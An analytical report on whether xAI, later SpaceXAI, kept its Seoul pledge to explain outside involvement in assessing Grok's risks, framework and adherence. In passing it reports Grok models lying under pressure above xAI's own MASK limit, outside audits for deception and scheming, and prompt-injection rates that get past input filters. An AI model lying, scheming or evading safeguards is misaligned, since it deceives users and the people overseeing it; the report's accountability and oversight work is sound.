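# xAI's Seoul pledge to explain external involvement in its risk assessments

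## What the pledge asks xAI to explain

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, eight voluntary pledges on how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. One of the signatories was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. In the last pledge, Commitment VIII, each company undertakes to explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing its models' risks and its own safety rules. Whether xAI has kept this pledge depends on what it has published and on how much the pledge requires, which is less clear than it first appears.

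The company signed the Seoul commitments as xAI but has since changed its name. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026 and became SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

The British government listed the first sixteen signatories in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining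 how it measures severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks grow too large. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France, and the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. xAI's own frameworks date from 2025. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the commitments as agreement on "basic safety standards" and as a foundation for domestic regulation.

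### The wording of Commitment VIII

AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text of the pledge in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under Commitment VIII, the signatories will "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks.

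An outsider needs access to a model to assess its risks, but can judge whether a framework is adequate just by reading it. To assess risks, a government institute might test whether the model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, or a hired team might try to get around its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Someone reviewing the framework asks whether the company has set its risk thresholds in sensible places and whether the safeguards it promises would be enough.

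Assessing adherence means checking whether the company ran the tests it said it would run and held back a release when its own rules required it. This takes internal records and probably interviews with staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes such a review as an independent party checking whether a company complies with an internal policy, a standard or a law. This is also the check that outsiders are most likely to neglect. When the commitments came out, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or to whether companies followed them.

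A company can therefore explain one of these without explaining the other two. For example, it may list several outside testers in a model card (the document that reports a model's tests and limits) without saying whether anyone outside the company has reviewed its framework. A full explanation must cover all three, though it could do so in a single sentence.

The phrase "external actors" is broad. The groups listed after "such as" are examples, so a commercial testing firm counts as much as a university does. Commitment I refers to "independent third-party evaluators", but Commitment VIII doesn't require independence, so a paid contractor counts too. The word "how" calls for more than a list of names, which wouldn't show what the outsiders did.

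The pledge sets no date for the explanation and does not require a new one for each model. It covers only frontier models, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company has some room to decide that a given release is not covered. In 2025, for example, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

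The text also doesn't specify who should receive the explanation. In Commitment VII, companies promise "public transparency", but in VIII they promise only to "explain". A company would have a weak case for explaining only privately to its government, because VIII is under a heading that commits companies to transparency to external actors, and VIII lists the public among those actors.

### Explaining and involving

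Read narrowly, Commitment VIII only requires disclosure. The words "if at all" allow for the possibility that no outsider takes part, and they would be redundant if VIII itself required companies to involve outsiders. On this reading, a company would meet the commitment by stating that no outsider takes part in any of the three assessments.

The sentence sets no minimum for outside involvement. "If at all" could grammatically apply to each group and each assessment separately, so that a company could leave academics out of model testing, for example, as long as someone from outside took part somewhere. But a reader has to bring that requirement in from elsewhere. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute seems to have done so when it summarised the pledge as meaning that external actors "should be engaged" in all three assessments. That summary drops the "if at all" and treats a duty to report whether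 outsiders are involved as a duty to involve them.

The broader reading has stronger support in the rest of the document. Under Commitment I, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies that those governments approve. Under Commitment II, companies should define thresholds, the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable, "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for xAI is the United States. The preamble goes further, with signatories affirming their commitment to implement current best practices. The first practice listed is "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, and a later one is giving third parties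 incentives to find and report problems.

The red-teaming line is the firmest of these because it lacks the "as appropriate" that qualifies the relevant parts of Commitments I and II. Never letting outsiders attack a company's frontier models would be hard to reconcile with that line, but it covers only model risks. Outside input on thresholds does concern the framework, but it comes while the framework is being written and is not a review of whether the finished document is adequate. The other commitments give the broad reading almost no support on adherence. Commitment VI has companies follow the earlier pledges through *internal* accountability and governance. Only Commitment VIII mentions outside checks on adherence, and it qualifies them with "if at all".

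The expectation of outside involvement comes from Commitments I and II and the preamble. Commitment VIII adds the duty to tell people about that involvement. A company with no outside testers can keep Commitment VIII by saying so, but its disclosure is then evidence that it has fallen short of that expectation.

Critics of Google have made much the same distinction. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, and *Fortune* asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google's spokesperson did not answer that question. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this silence potentially violated Commitment VIII. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI called the failure to state whether governments had taken part an explicit violation of VIII, but said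 Google had broken only the "spirit" of Commitment I by publishing late and leaving external testing out of its initial report. By then Google had added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card. PauseAI did not think this remedied the breach, because the card did not name the testers or mention governments.

In August 2025 more than sixty British parliamentarians took up the complaint. In an open letter, PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they relied on paragraph VIII to ask Google to specify, for each release, which government agencies and third parties are involved and exactly when they test. Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third-party testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. The demand for names and dates is sensible, but it goes beyond the text of paragraph VIII,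 in which companies pledged to explain how outsiders are involved. A company could do that informatively without naming anybody.

### Secrecy, changes of approach and enforcement

Under Commitment VII, companies pledge to be transparent with the public about how they carry out Commitments I to VI. The pledge has an exception for details that would make models more dangerous or give away commercial secrets, if that harm would be out of proportion to what society gains from openness. They should still give the more detailed information to trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time that this exception limits the public promise. The commitment also leaves open who should receive which information, a question Belfield (2025) discusses in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*.

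On its wording, the exception in Commitment VII does not extend to Commitment VIII. It qualifies the duty to be open about Commitments I to VI, and VIII comes afterwards with no exception of its own. xAI's best argument for extending it would be that an outside evaluation is one way of carrying out Commitment I, so the details of that evaluation arguably fall under VII and its exception. The heading above both pledges also promises only that companies will be "appropriately" transparent.

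The argument for withholding information is a good one for some details, such as the questions an evaluator used to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents. It is much harder to see how disclosing whether outsiders took part could increase any risk. The evaluator's name is the difficult case, because a contract may keep it confidential, but the company could still describe the kind of organization it hired and the work that organization did.

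The preamble also commits signatories to explain any changes. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to all eight commitments, including Commitment VIII, "may evolve", and when they do the companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". If xAI described a role for outside reviewers in one version of its framework and removed it from the next, it would owe the public an explanation. This promise has no secrecy exception either, and a private briefing would not be enough because the updates must be public.

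The commitments are voluntary, and the text names nobody to enforce them. PauseAI acknowledges in its account of Google's conduct that they were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". The British government, which helped to broker them, has been reluctant to judge whether companies have complied. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about what the government was doing to make signatories keep their promises. Clark said the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and mentioned continuing discussions with developers, but no sanction, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked the same day to assess Google's compliance, Clark repeated the expectation and gave no verdict, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

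Signatories have faced only slight consequences for breaking even the plainest promise. The list of signatories later grew to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published a framework by November 2025. Most judgments of compliance have come from journalists and campaigners, including the group behind the Seoul Tracker, a public report card on the signatories. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the original announcement that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". A House of Commons committee has since asked the government whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies remain sufficient.

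### Three invented disclosures

A statement can satisfy the narrow reading and fail the broad one. Suppose xAI had published this invented statement: "No one outside the company takes part in assessing our models' risks, the adequacy of our framework or our adherence to it." If true, it would satisfy the narrow reading completely, because it clearly covers all three assessments. It would fail the broad reading, mainly because of the line on red-teaming. xAI could defend the lack of outside evaluations and outside advice on thresholds under Commitments I and II by saying that they were not "appropriate" in its case. But to excuse the absence of external red-teaming, it would have to maintain that the practice no longer counts as best practice.

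Now suppose that the sentence were "We may consult outside experts where we judge it useful." This is worse, although it sounds more cooperative. It is true both of a company that consults experts every week and of one that never has, so a reader cannot answer even the "if at all" part of the question. It fails the narrow reading and gives no evidence of the involvement that the broad one expects. In its defence, a company writing a framework before it has tested a model can only describe what it intends, and a rule for *when* it will consult experts would then be a partial explanation. But "where we judge it useful" is hardly a rule, and the defence no longer applies once a model has been released.

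Graders of safety frameworks are sometimes more lenient toward such language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 50% for third-party vetting of its safeguards and called the commitment discretionary. One passage it cited provided for advice from internal or external experts "where needed". But the study was scoring promises about future vetting, which have some value even when they leave room for discretion. Commitment VIII asks for an account of who is involved, and saying who "may" be involved provides very little of that.

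The last invented disclosure is the most detailed: "Before release, Evaluator X, a testing firm that we paid, spent three weeks trying to obtain help with biological weapons from the model. It had access to a version without safeguards, and we weighed its findings in our decision to release." This meets both readings on model risks. It identifies who tested the model, for what and with what access, and a firm with an ordinary user's account learns far less than one that can switch the safeguards off. But the statement does not cover the framework or adherence to it. Taken alone, it answers less of Commitment VIII than the bare "no one" did, and xAI would have to add a line such as "No outsider has reviewed our framework or our adherence to it" to satisfy the narrow reading in full. The broad reading would also require xAI to say who, if anyone, advised on the thresholds. The text does not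 strictly require the evaluator's name, but only a name would let a journalist call the firm and ask whether the testing took place.

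## The case that xAI has explained who takes part

xAI has published much more about outsiders than a bare "no one". The information is scattered over three safety frameworks from 2025 and a series of model cards, and the best case for the company is a reconstruction from those documents. xAI doesn't mention the Seoul commitments in any of the three frameworks, so it does not present them as its answer to Commitment VIII. That is a minor objection, because the pledge doesn't require a company to label its explanation or to put it all in one place.

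### The outsiders in the frameworks

xAI made its firmest promise first, in February 2025, when its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* committed the company to testing Grok's safeguards with "both internal and qualified external red teams". xAI would also let "trusted third-party safety auditors" get answers that Grok doesn't give ordinary users, to investigate its dangerous capabilities. It invited researchers to contribute better benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and said it might offer bounties to improve the safeguards. All this applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI kept these passages when it revised the draft.

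The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed in August, about three months after xAI's own deadline. In it the company names four organisations that helped with biological and chemical weapons. They are SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; RAND, a policy research institute; and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit network of researchers. xAI describes a "close collaboration" with their experts to identify five critical steps at which Grok should withhold detailed help:

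- planning an attack
- getting around controls on supplies and equipment
- acquiring or producing the materials
- understanding the theory, such as what makes a pathogen more transmissible
- carrying out the laboratory methods

AI filters watch conversations for these topics and return a brief refusal.

SecureBio also helped xAI build an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI requires a system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions before it is deployed. On hacking, xAI cites "independent third-party assessments" in which its models had to find many exploits and chain them together in realistic tasks. According to these assessments, the models performed below the level of a human professional, and xAI gives this as its reason for relying on its basic refusal policy against cyber attacks.

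xAI repeated nearly all of this in December, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and issued a further framework in June 2026. In the December text it added that it consults outside standards every year, including NIST's guidance on AI risk and the red-teaming practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

xAI can therefore claim to have covered every group that Commitment VIII lists. NIST belongs to its home government, and SecureBio and RAND count as civil society. xAI also mentions working with academic researchers and private testing firms to identify the critical steps. As for the public, anyone can comment on Grok's answers on X, Musk's social network, and xAI says that it monitors these exchanges for signs of risk.

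xAI can also say something about each of the three assessments. The hacking tests concern model risks. The four organisations are relevant to the adequacy of the framework because their advice shaped what its biological and chemical safeguards cover. SecureBio's work on the benchmark looks like the "input from trusted actors" that Commitment II expects when companies set thresholds. On adherence, xAI describes only internal reviews, and it could argue that this shows readers no outsider takes part. On the narrow reading, that would be enough to keep the pledge.

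### Designing a safeguard and assessing a model

The list of names makes the claim about adequacy look stronger than it is. The four organisations helped to write one part of the framework, and xAI does not say that any of them judged the finished document. An expert who advises on which laboratory methods Grok should refuse to explain may have no view on whether 1 in 20 is a safe limit. The same expert may never have tested Grok or looked at the half of the framework about losing control of AI.

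xAI also gives no account of how the collaboration worked. NIST staff might have spent weeks on the list of critical steps or commented on it once. xAI does not cite anything by the four organisations that describes their part, so the frameworks offer only its own word for it.

SecureBio comes closest to assessing risk, because xAI can put the same questions to every new model. But xAI runs the test itself, and it credits SecureBio with helping to build the benchmark, not with choosing the limit. The results are also hard to trace. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests and 0% of restricted chemistry requests. When the requests included a prompt injection, text meant to trick the system, the filter missed 20% and 12%.

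xAI does not say whether the "internal dataset" behind these figures is the SecureBio benchmark, or whether the 1-in-20 limit covers requests designed to trick the filter. The figures don't prove a breach, because the model itself may refuse a request that the filter lets through. They do show that the limit could mean quite different things, and anyone reviewing the framework's adequacy would have to ask which one xAI intends.

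The hacking assessments provide real but very limited evidence about model risks. xAI does not name the assessors, describe their access, or give the number of tasks or the scores. In December it repeated its sentence about "current models" word for word, although it had released Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 since August. A reader of the framework can't tell whether the assessors had tested the newer models or xAI had left the old sentence in place.

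Both frameworks have a section on "public transparency and third-party review", but it describes no third-party review. xAI says there that it "may publish" reviews of its own adherence, its benchmark results, the share of its code that its models write, and a survey of its employees. The section mentions outsiders only as possible readers. xAI may give unredacted versions to vetted external red teams or government agencies "as necessities dictate", which does not commit it to sharing anything.

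Both later texts omit the promise of external red teams. xAI also weakened its promise about safety auditors. In February it said it "will" let them bypass Grok's refusals, but from August it said only that it "may". xAI gives no reason in the frameworks for either change, although the preamble commits it to explaining such changes. It could reply that the February text was only a draft, or that it kept using outside testers but stopped promising to. The second reply is stronger, but the model cards only partly support it.

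### Outside testers in the model cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the framework. In it xAI writes that "third-party testing" puts Grok 4's ability to carry out a complete cyber attack below that of a human professional. This is presumably the testing that the framework describes, and the card adds no name, method or score. xAI ran its own hacking test with Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect is open-source software, so its use does not mean that the institute tested Grok.

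xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) mentions no outside testers and describes the company's assessment of hacking risk as "unchanged" from Grok 4. xAI seems to have carried over the earlier conclusion without asking for a new test. This is defensible, since Grok 4 Fast solved fewer of the challenges in xAI's own hacking test than Grok 4 did (30% versus 43%).

The Grok 4.1 card of November 2025 doesn't mention outside testers either. It cites RAND only as a source of human scores to compare with the model's. xAI calls its testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's, which doesn't make clear whether there was another round of outside hacking tests. xAI also admits that its earlier figures for how often Grok refused harmful requests came only from English prompts, although it had described a test in six languages. To its credit, xAI found and disclosed this error itself, but an outsider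 repeating the test might have caught it sooner.

xAI gave its fullest account of outside testing in April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Third-party evaluators received an early version of the model and tried to get around its refusals in a range of domains, "with a focus on catastrophic risk". Evaluators also audited the model for deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers did not give it. The card therefore covers when outsiders tested the model and what they looked for, which goes a good way towards explaining "how".

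But xAI does not name the outside evaluators who looked for scheming, report what they found, or say whether it changed anything as a result. The card's figures are for the final version unless it says otherwise, and the evaluators had an earlier one.

Companies that resell a model can also test it. Microsoft offers Grok 4.3 to its cloud customers on a page titled *Grok 4.3*, where it mentions its own safety evaluations and refers readers to xAI's model card for the evaluations xAI ran. Tests by resellers are outside assessments, but Commitment VIII leaves it to xAI to explain them.

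By July 2026 the company was publishing as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) credits outside firms such as Datacurve and Artificial Analysis with running tests of coding and office work, but it mentions no outside safety testers. SpaceXAI added none when it revised the card six days later. This omission is harder to excuse than the one about Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of a model that outsiders had already tested, because Grok 4.5 was the first of a new family and SpaceXAI called it its most intelligent model yet.

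SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) again mentions outside safety testers. The company gave third-party evaluators an "unrestricted configuration" of the model and reports that they "corroborated" its own results on hacking. That is the more valuable kind of access, but SpaceXAI reports nothing else about their findings. It doesn't list their tests, give any scores or indicate whether they disagreed with it on anything.

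One named firm, Scale AI, ran a safety test of how reliably Grok 4.6 handles requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model got 97.9% right. The footnote crediting Scale AI also seems to cover an identical figure for Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI had printed in the revised July card without saying who ran the test. If so, the company had left out an outsider's role in testing Grok 4.5, and a card that mentions no outside involvement is poor evidence that there was none.

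At the end of the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI thanks fourteen "evaluation partners" by name. Most of them ran tests of coding, office work or engineering. SpaceXAI discloses that Normal Factory tested how well Grok designs mechanical parts, but not who received the version without safeguards and tested its hacking ability. Commitment VIII doesn't require names, but SpaceXAI gives them for other tests and withholds them where outside confirmation would matter most.

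xAI has partly explained outside involvement in its assessments of model risks. It reports some outside safety testing for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, but doesn't report any for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5. The pledge doesn't require a new explanation for each model, so xAI could argue that the three fuller cards are enough. That argument would be more convincing if the other cards said whether anyone from outside took part.

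### Adherence

The case is weakest on adherence. In the August framework, xAI commits to "regularly review" its own adherence and to let employees report breaches anonymously. In December it added "periodic audits", but assigned them to its "risk owners", the people responsible for reducing the risks, who would be auditing their own work. xAI never says that outsiders are excluded from these reviews, and its remark about unredacted versions leaves open the possibility that a government agency or a red team sees the results. A reader can guess that nobody outside xAI checks its adherence, but xAI pledged to explain any external involvement, so readers should not have to guess.

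The Grok 4 Fast card shows why such a check would be useful. In August 2025 xAI said it would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A month later xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast lied 47% of the time with reasoning on and 63% with it off. An extra instruction to be honest lowered the second figure to 54%, still over the 50% limit, and xAI had not included that instruction in the system prompt it deployed.

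xAI doesn't mention the limit in the card. It might answer that the limit applies only to the reasoning mode, or to some average of the two, and the framework is vague enough to allow either answer. An outside reviewer could ask xAI which it meant and whether anyone had considered the question before the release. In its 2025 frameworks, xAI gives nobody outside the company that job.

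## The case that xAI has not kept the pledge

Much of what xAI had explained about outsiders in its 2025 frameworks is missing from the one that took effect on 30 June 2026.

### The June 2026 framework

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) no longer names SecureBio, RAND, the EBRC or NIST as collaborators. In December, xAI credited their experts with helping to find the critical steps at which Grok should withhold help. The June version has only "xAI works to identify such inhibiting steps", and mentions NIST only as a source of standards. xAI also removed its sentence about independent assessments of Grok's hacking ability and the whole section on public transparency and third-party review, which had allowed for sharing unredacted results with outsiders.

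A few possible roles for outsiders remain. xAI says it gathers background information on each risk through methods "such as" expert interviews or panels, surveys and community consultations. Its model evaluations "may include" red-teaming, and it also considers evidence from "human expert red-teaming" when deciding if a model has reached a risk threshold. It does not say that these experts come from outside the company. Users and companies that build on Grok can send feedback, which xAI treats as one source of warnings about incidents. xAI will also send incident reports to the authorities where the law requires them, but these reports come after a failure and give the authorities no part in assessing the model beforehand.

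xAI's list of evaluation methods matches, almost word for word, the examples in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI cites the code for its terminology, so it isn't hiding the borrowing. But a borrowed list of things an evaluation "may include" is weak evidence of what xAI does. The framework also has no counterpart to the code's passage on independent external evaluators.

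The clearest outside check left in the framework is on information security. xAI says "SOC 2 Type II evaluations" support its security standards. In these evaluations, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit can show that xAI properly restricts access to its systems, but not whether Grok would help someone make a weapon or whether xAI followed its own rules before a release.

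xAI gives no reason for the deletions in the June text. It says only that it may change its approach as it gains experience, which could accompany any revision at all. If xAI has stopped working with the four organisations, the preamble to the Seoul commitments requires a public update with reasons. If it still works with them, it has withdrawn its explanation of their role while the role continues. A reader of the June framework can't tell which is true.

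xAI's best reply is that model cards are now the place for this information. Less than two months after the framework took effect, the company reported in the Grok 4.6 card that outside evaluators had tested the model without its usual restrictions. That is a fair answer on model risks. It doesn't work for the adequacy of the framework, because the advice of the four organisations was the main evidence xAI had offered there, and a test of Grok's hacking ability is no substitute for it.

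### The deleted account of British testing

xAI had already withdrawn a much better explanation in August 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a watchdog called AI Lab Watch, describes the change in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. In the first published version of the Grok 4 model card, xAI named the UK AI Security Institute as the third party that had tested the model's hacking ability. It also included a paragraph about the institute's work, which Stein-Perlman reproduces.

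According to that paragraph, the institute tested whether Grok 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons and whether it could carry out cyberattacks on its own. A version without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert create such a weapon, as other companies' leading models did. The hacking result xAI reported matches one in its August framework, from the same kind of test. The framework credits that result only to "independent third-party assessments", so the institute probably carried out those assessments.

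This paragraph identified who had tested the model, what they tested for, what kind of access they had and what they found. On model risks, it would be hard to ask for much more under Commitment VIII. But xAI removed the paragraph on 21 or 22 August, a day or two after the date on the card. According to Stein-Perlman, the company did not announce the change or update the date. xAI kept the conclusion that Grok 4 is a weaker hacker than a professional, and attributed it to unnamed "third-party testing".

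There may be an innocent explanation, such as the institute objecting to xAI's summary or asking xAI to remove its name. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some of the testing by the British and American government institutes. Stein-Perlman did not know what had happened, but found it "somewhat suspicious" that xAI had removed the evaluator's name and kept the claim. xAI had not replied when Stein-Perlman republished the post a week later.

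Even if there was a request for confidentiality, xAI could probably have disclosed something. It could have asked to keep a sentence stating that a government body had tested an unprotected version of Grok 4 for weapons and hacking risks. The secrecy exception in Commitment VII, if it applied at all, would hardly cover such a general fact.

Before August, xAI had explained even less. When Grok 4 came out in July without a card, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless". Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and "whether they were done properly", as Nolan reported. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. xAI didn't respond when *Fortune* asked whether a card existed. Commitment VIII sets no date, so the wait of more than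 a month wasn't a clear breach, but people were using Grok 4 before xAI had told them whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

### An outside check on adherence

Stein-Perlman also checked whether xAI had kept to its framework. A note at the end of the forum version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* discusses Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released about a week after publishing the framework. xAI reported that the model lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, above the framework's 50% limit.

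This is a clearer case than Grok 4 Fast, which exceeded the limit in only one of its two modes. xAI argued in the card that Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. Those may be good reasons to think the model was safe, but the framework's limit had no exception for weaker models or for coding models. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding it. When The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* covered the story, Stein-Perlman accused the company of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

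xAI could turn this episode to its advantage. It had published both the limit and the result, so anyone could compare them, and it might say that this is how the public takes part in assessing its adherence. The argument has some force, but Commitment VIII asks a company to explain such a role, and xAI has never presented its model cards as an invitation to check its compliance.

The June 2026 framework also makes this kind of check much harder. xAI has removed the limits on MASK and on restricted questions, and now refers to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins" without giving figures. An outsider who reads in a future card that a model lied 72% of the time will have no published limit to compare that figure with.

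### The Seoul Tracker

The best-known attempt to grade companies on the Seoul commitments themselves predates most of this. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, launched its Seoul Tracker in February 2025, when the safety frameworks were due. The highest grade was a B-, which Anthropic received, and six of the sixteen companies got an F (The Midas Project, 2025). The tracker listed xAI among the ten companies that had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment.

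The announcement doesn't give xAI's letter grade, and xAI's place among the ten doesn't reveal it, because there were only six Fs and at least four of the ten must have done better. The announcement also doesn't grade Commitment VIII separately. It describes the promise as adopting "red line" policies for evaluating risk, and its main criticism is that companies' risk thresholds were vague and incomplete. xAI could have fallen short on thresholds alone, so the result can't show that it broke its pledge to explain outside involvement.

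Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, told readers in a forum post not to take the grades "too seriously" and to treat the tracker as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Johnston planned to update it as companies published or revised their policies. The February grades predate all of xAI's finished frameworks and model cards, so they cannot be used to judge its later conduct.

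The Midas Project also campaigns against xAI's safety practices. WIRED reported that the group signed a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors view SpaceX before its stock market listing. Readers therefore have reason to check the group's evidence before accepting its grades, though its campaigning doesn't make the evidence wrong.

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI said that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The Midas Project took this to mean 10 May and pointed out that xAI had missed the date, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI's finished framework is dated 20 August.

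The deadline was xAI's own and has no direct connection with Commitment VIII. The delay matters because the draft covered no existing model and xAI had not yet published a model card. For fifteen months after signing the Seoul commitments, the company therefore had no framework or model card explaining how outsiders helped to assess any model that people could use.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

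The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent and more detailed assessment in July 2026. The assessment covered nine AI companies and used 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, and seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. xAI got an F overall and fell from fourth place to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. It got a D- for risk assessment.

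Most of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators do not concern Commitment VIII. One covers the Seoul commitments by name, but the institute defines it as measuring whether companies developed safety frameworks. The most relevant indicator is about outside safety testing before a model's release. The table shows what the institute recorded for each company, beside the company's overall grade for risk assessment.

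| Company and model | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Names Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the British and American government institutes | C+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Names the UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Names eight organisations, including Scale AI and SecureBio | D+ |
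| xAI, Grok 4.1 | "Not specified in the system card" | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | States that it commissioned none | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention | F |

The entry for xAI is correct for Grok 4.1 but unfair to the company as a whole. By 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI had published its Grok 4.20 card, which describes outside testing more fully. The institute's benchmark results are for the even newer Grok 4.3, yet its sheet on risk assessment relies on a card from November 2025. But the cut-off also helped xAI, because the institute did not criticise it for the deletions in the June framework.

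The comparison with other companies weakens the argument that confidentiality prevents xAI from saying more. Four of its competitors name outside testers, and three of the four name a government institute or a specialist firm that tests for cyber or biological risks. OpenAI also describes its terms. It pays some evaluators, gives all of them free use of its models for their work, and requires them to get its approval before publishing results from pre-release testing. These terms limit the evaluators' independence, and the expert panel criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their evaluators. But readers who know the terms can take them into account, which they can't do with xAI's anonymous evaluators.

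Some of this detail comes from the survey, which had six questions on outside testing. Five companies replied, but xAI did not, although it had answered for the previous edition. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to answer a nonprofit's questionnaire, so this isn't a breach in itself, but replying would have been an easy way to supply the explanation missing from the model cards.

The institute also looked for independent reviews, in which outside experts verify a company's own safety evaluations and judge their quality. It found no mention of one at any of the nine companies, so xAI was no worse than its rivals on the most demanding form of outside scrutiny. However, Anthropic got credit for promising third-party audits in its framework, while the panel criticised xAI's for lacking "any advisory, audit, or oversight body". The panel gave xAI's framework a D. It used indicators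 and evidence from SaferAI, another nonprofit that rates frameworks, but decided the scores itself.

xAI does pay members of the public to report flaws, through a bug bounty programme with typical rewards of $100 to $20,000. According to the institute, the programme covers ordinary security faults, and xAI explicitly excludes problems with its models' behaviour. In contrast, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably defeats its safeguards. The exclusion counts against xAI on the broad reading of the pledge, because the preamble lists incentives for outsiders to find and report problems among the best practices. On the narrow reading it is to xAI's credit, since a clear statement that outsiders have no paid role here is itself an explanation.

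### What the grades measure

xAI can reply to all these scorecards that they measure good practice, whereas Commitment VIII asks only for an explanation. The institute's indicator on outside testing rewards companies for giving evaluators deep access, freedom to choose their methods and the right to publish. The pledge requires none of these things.

Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. That fully answers the "if at all" part of the question, at least for one kind of model assessment. Z.ai still received an F for risk assessment, lower than the D- that xAI received for a card that did not make clear whether there had been any outside testing. Each grade covers six indicators, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an overall grade reveals little about whether a company has kept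 Commitment VIII.

The reply answers the criticism based on xAI's F and D- grades and its place on the Seoul Tracker's list. It doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's evidence about the Grok 4 card or the criticism of the June 2026 deletions, because in both cases critics are objecting to the loss of an explanation. It also doesn't address adherence, since xAI has yet to say whether any outsider checks it. Z.ai's answer to the survey suggests that admitting to having no outside checks does a company very little harm.

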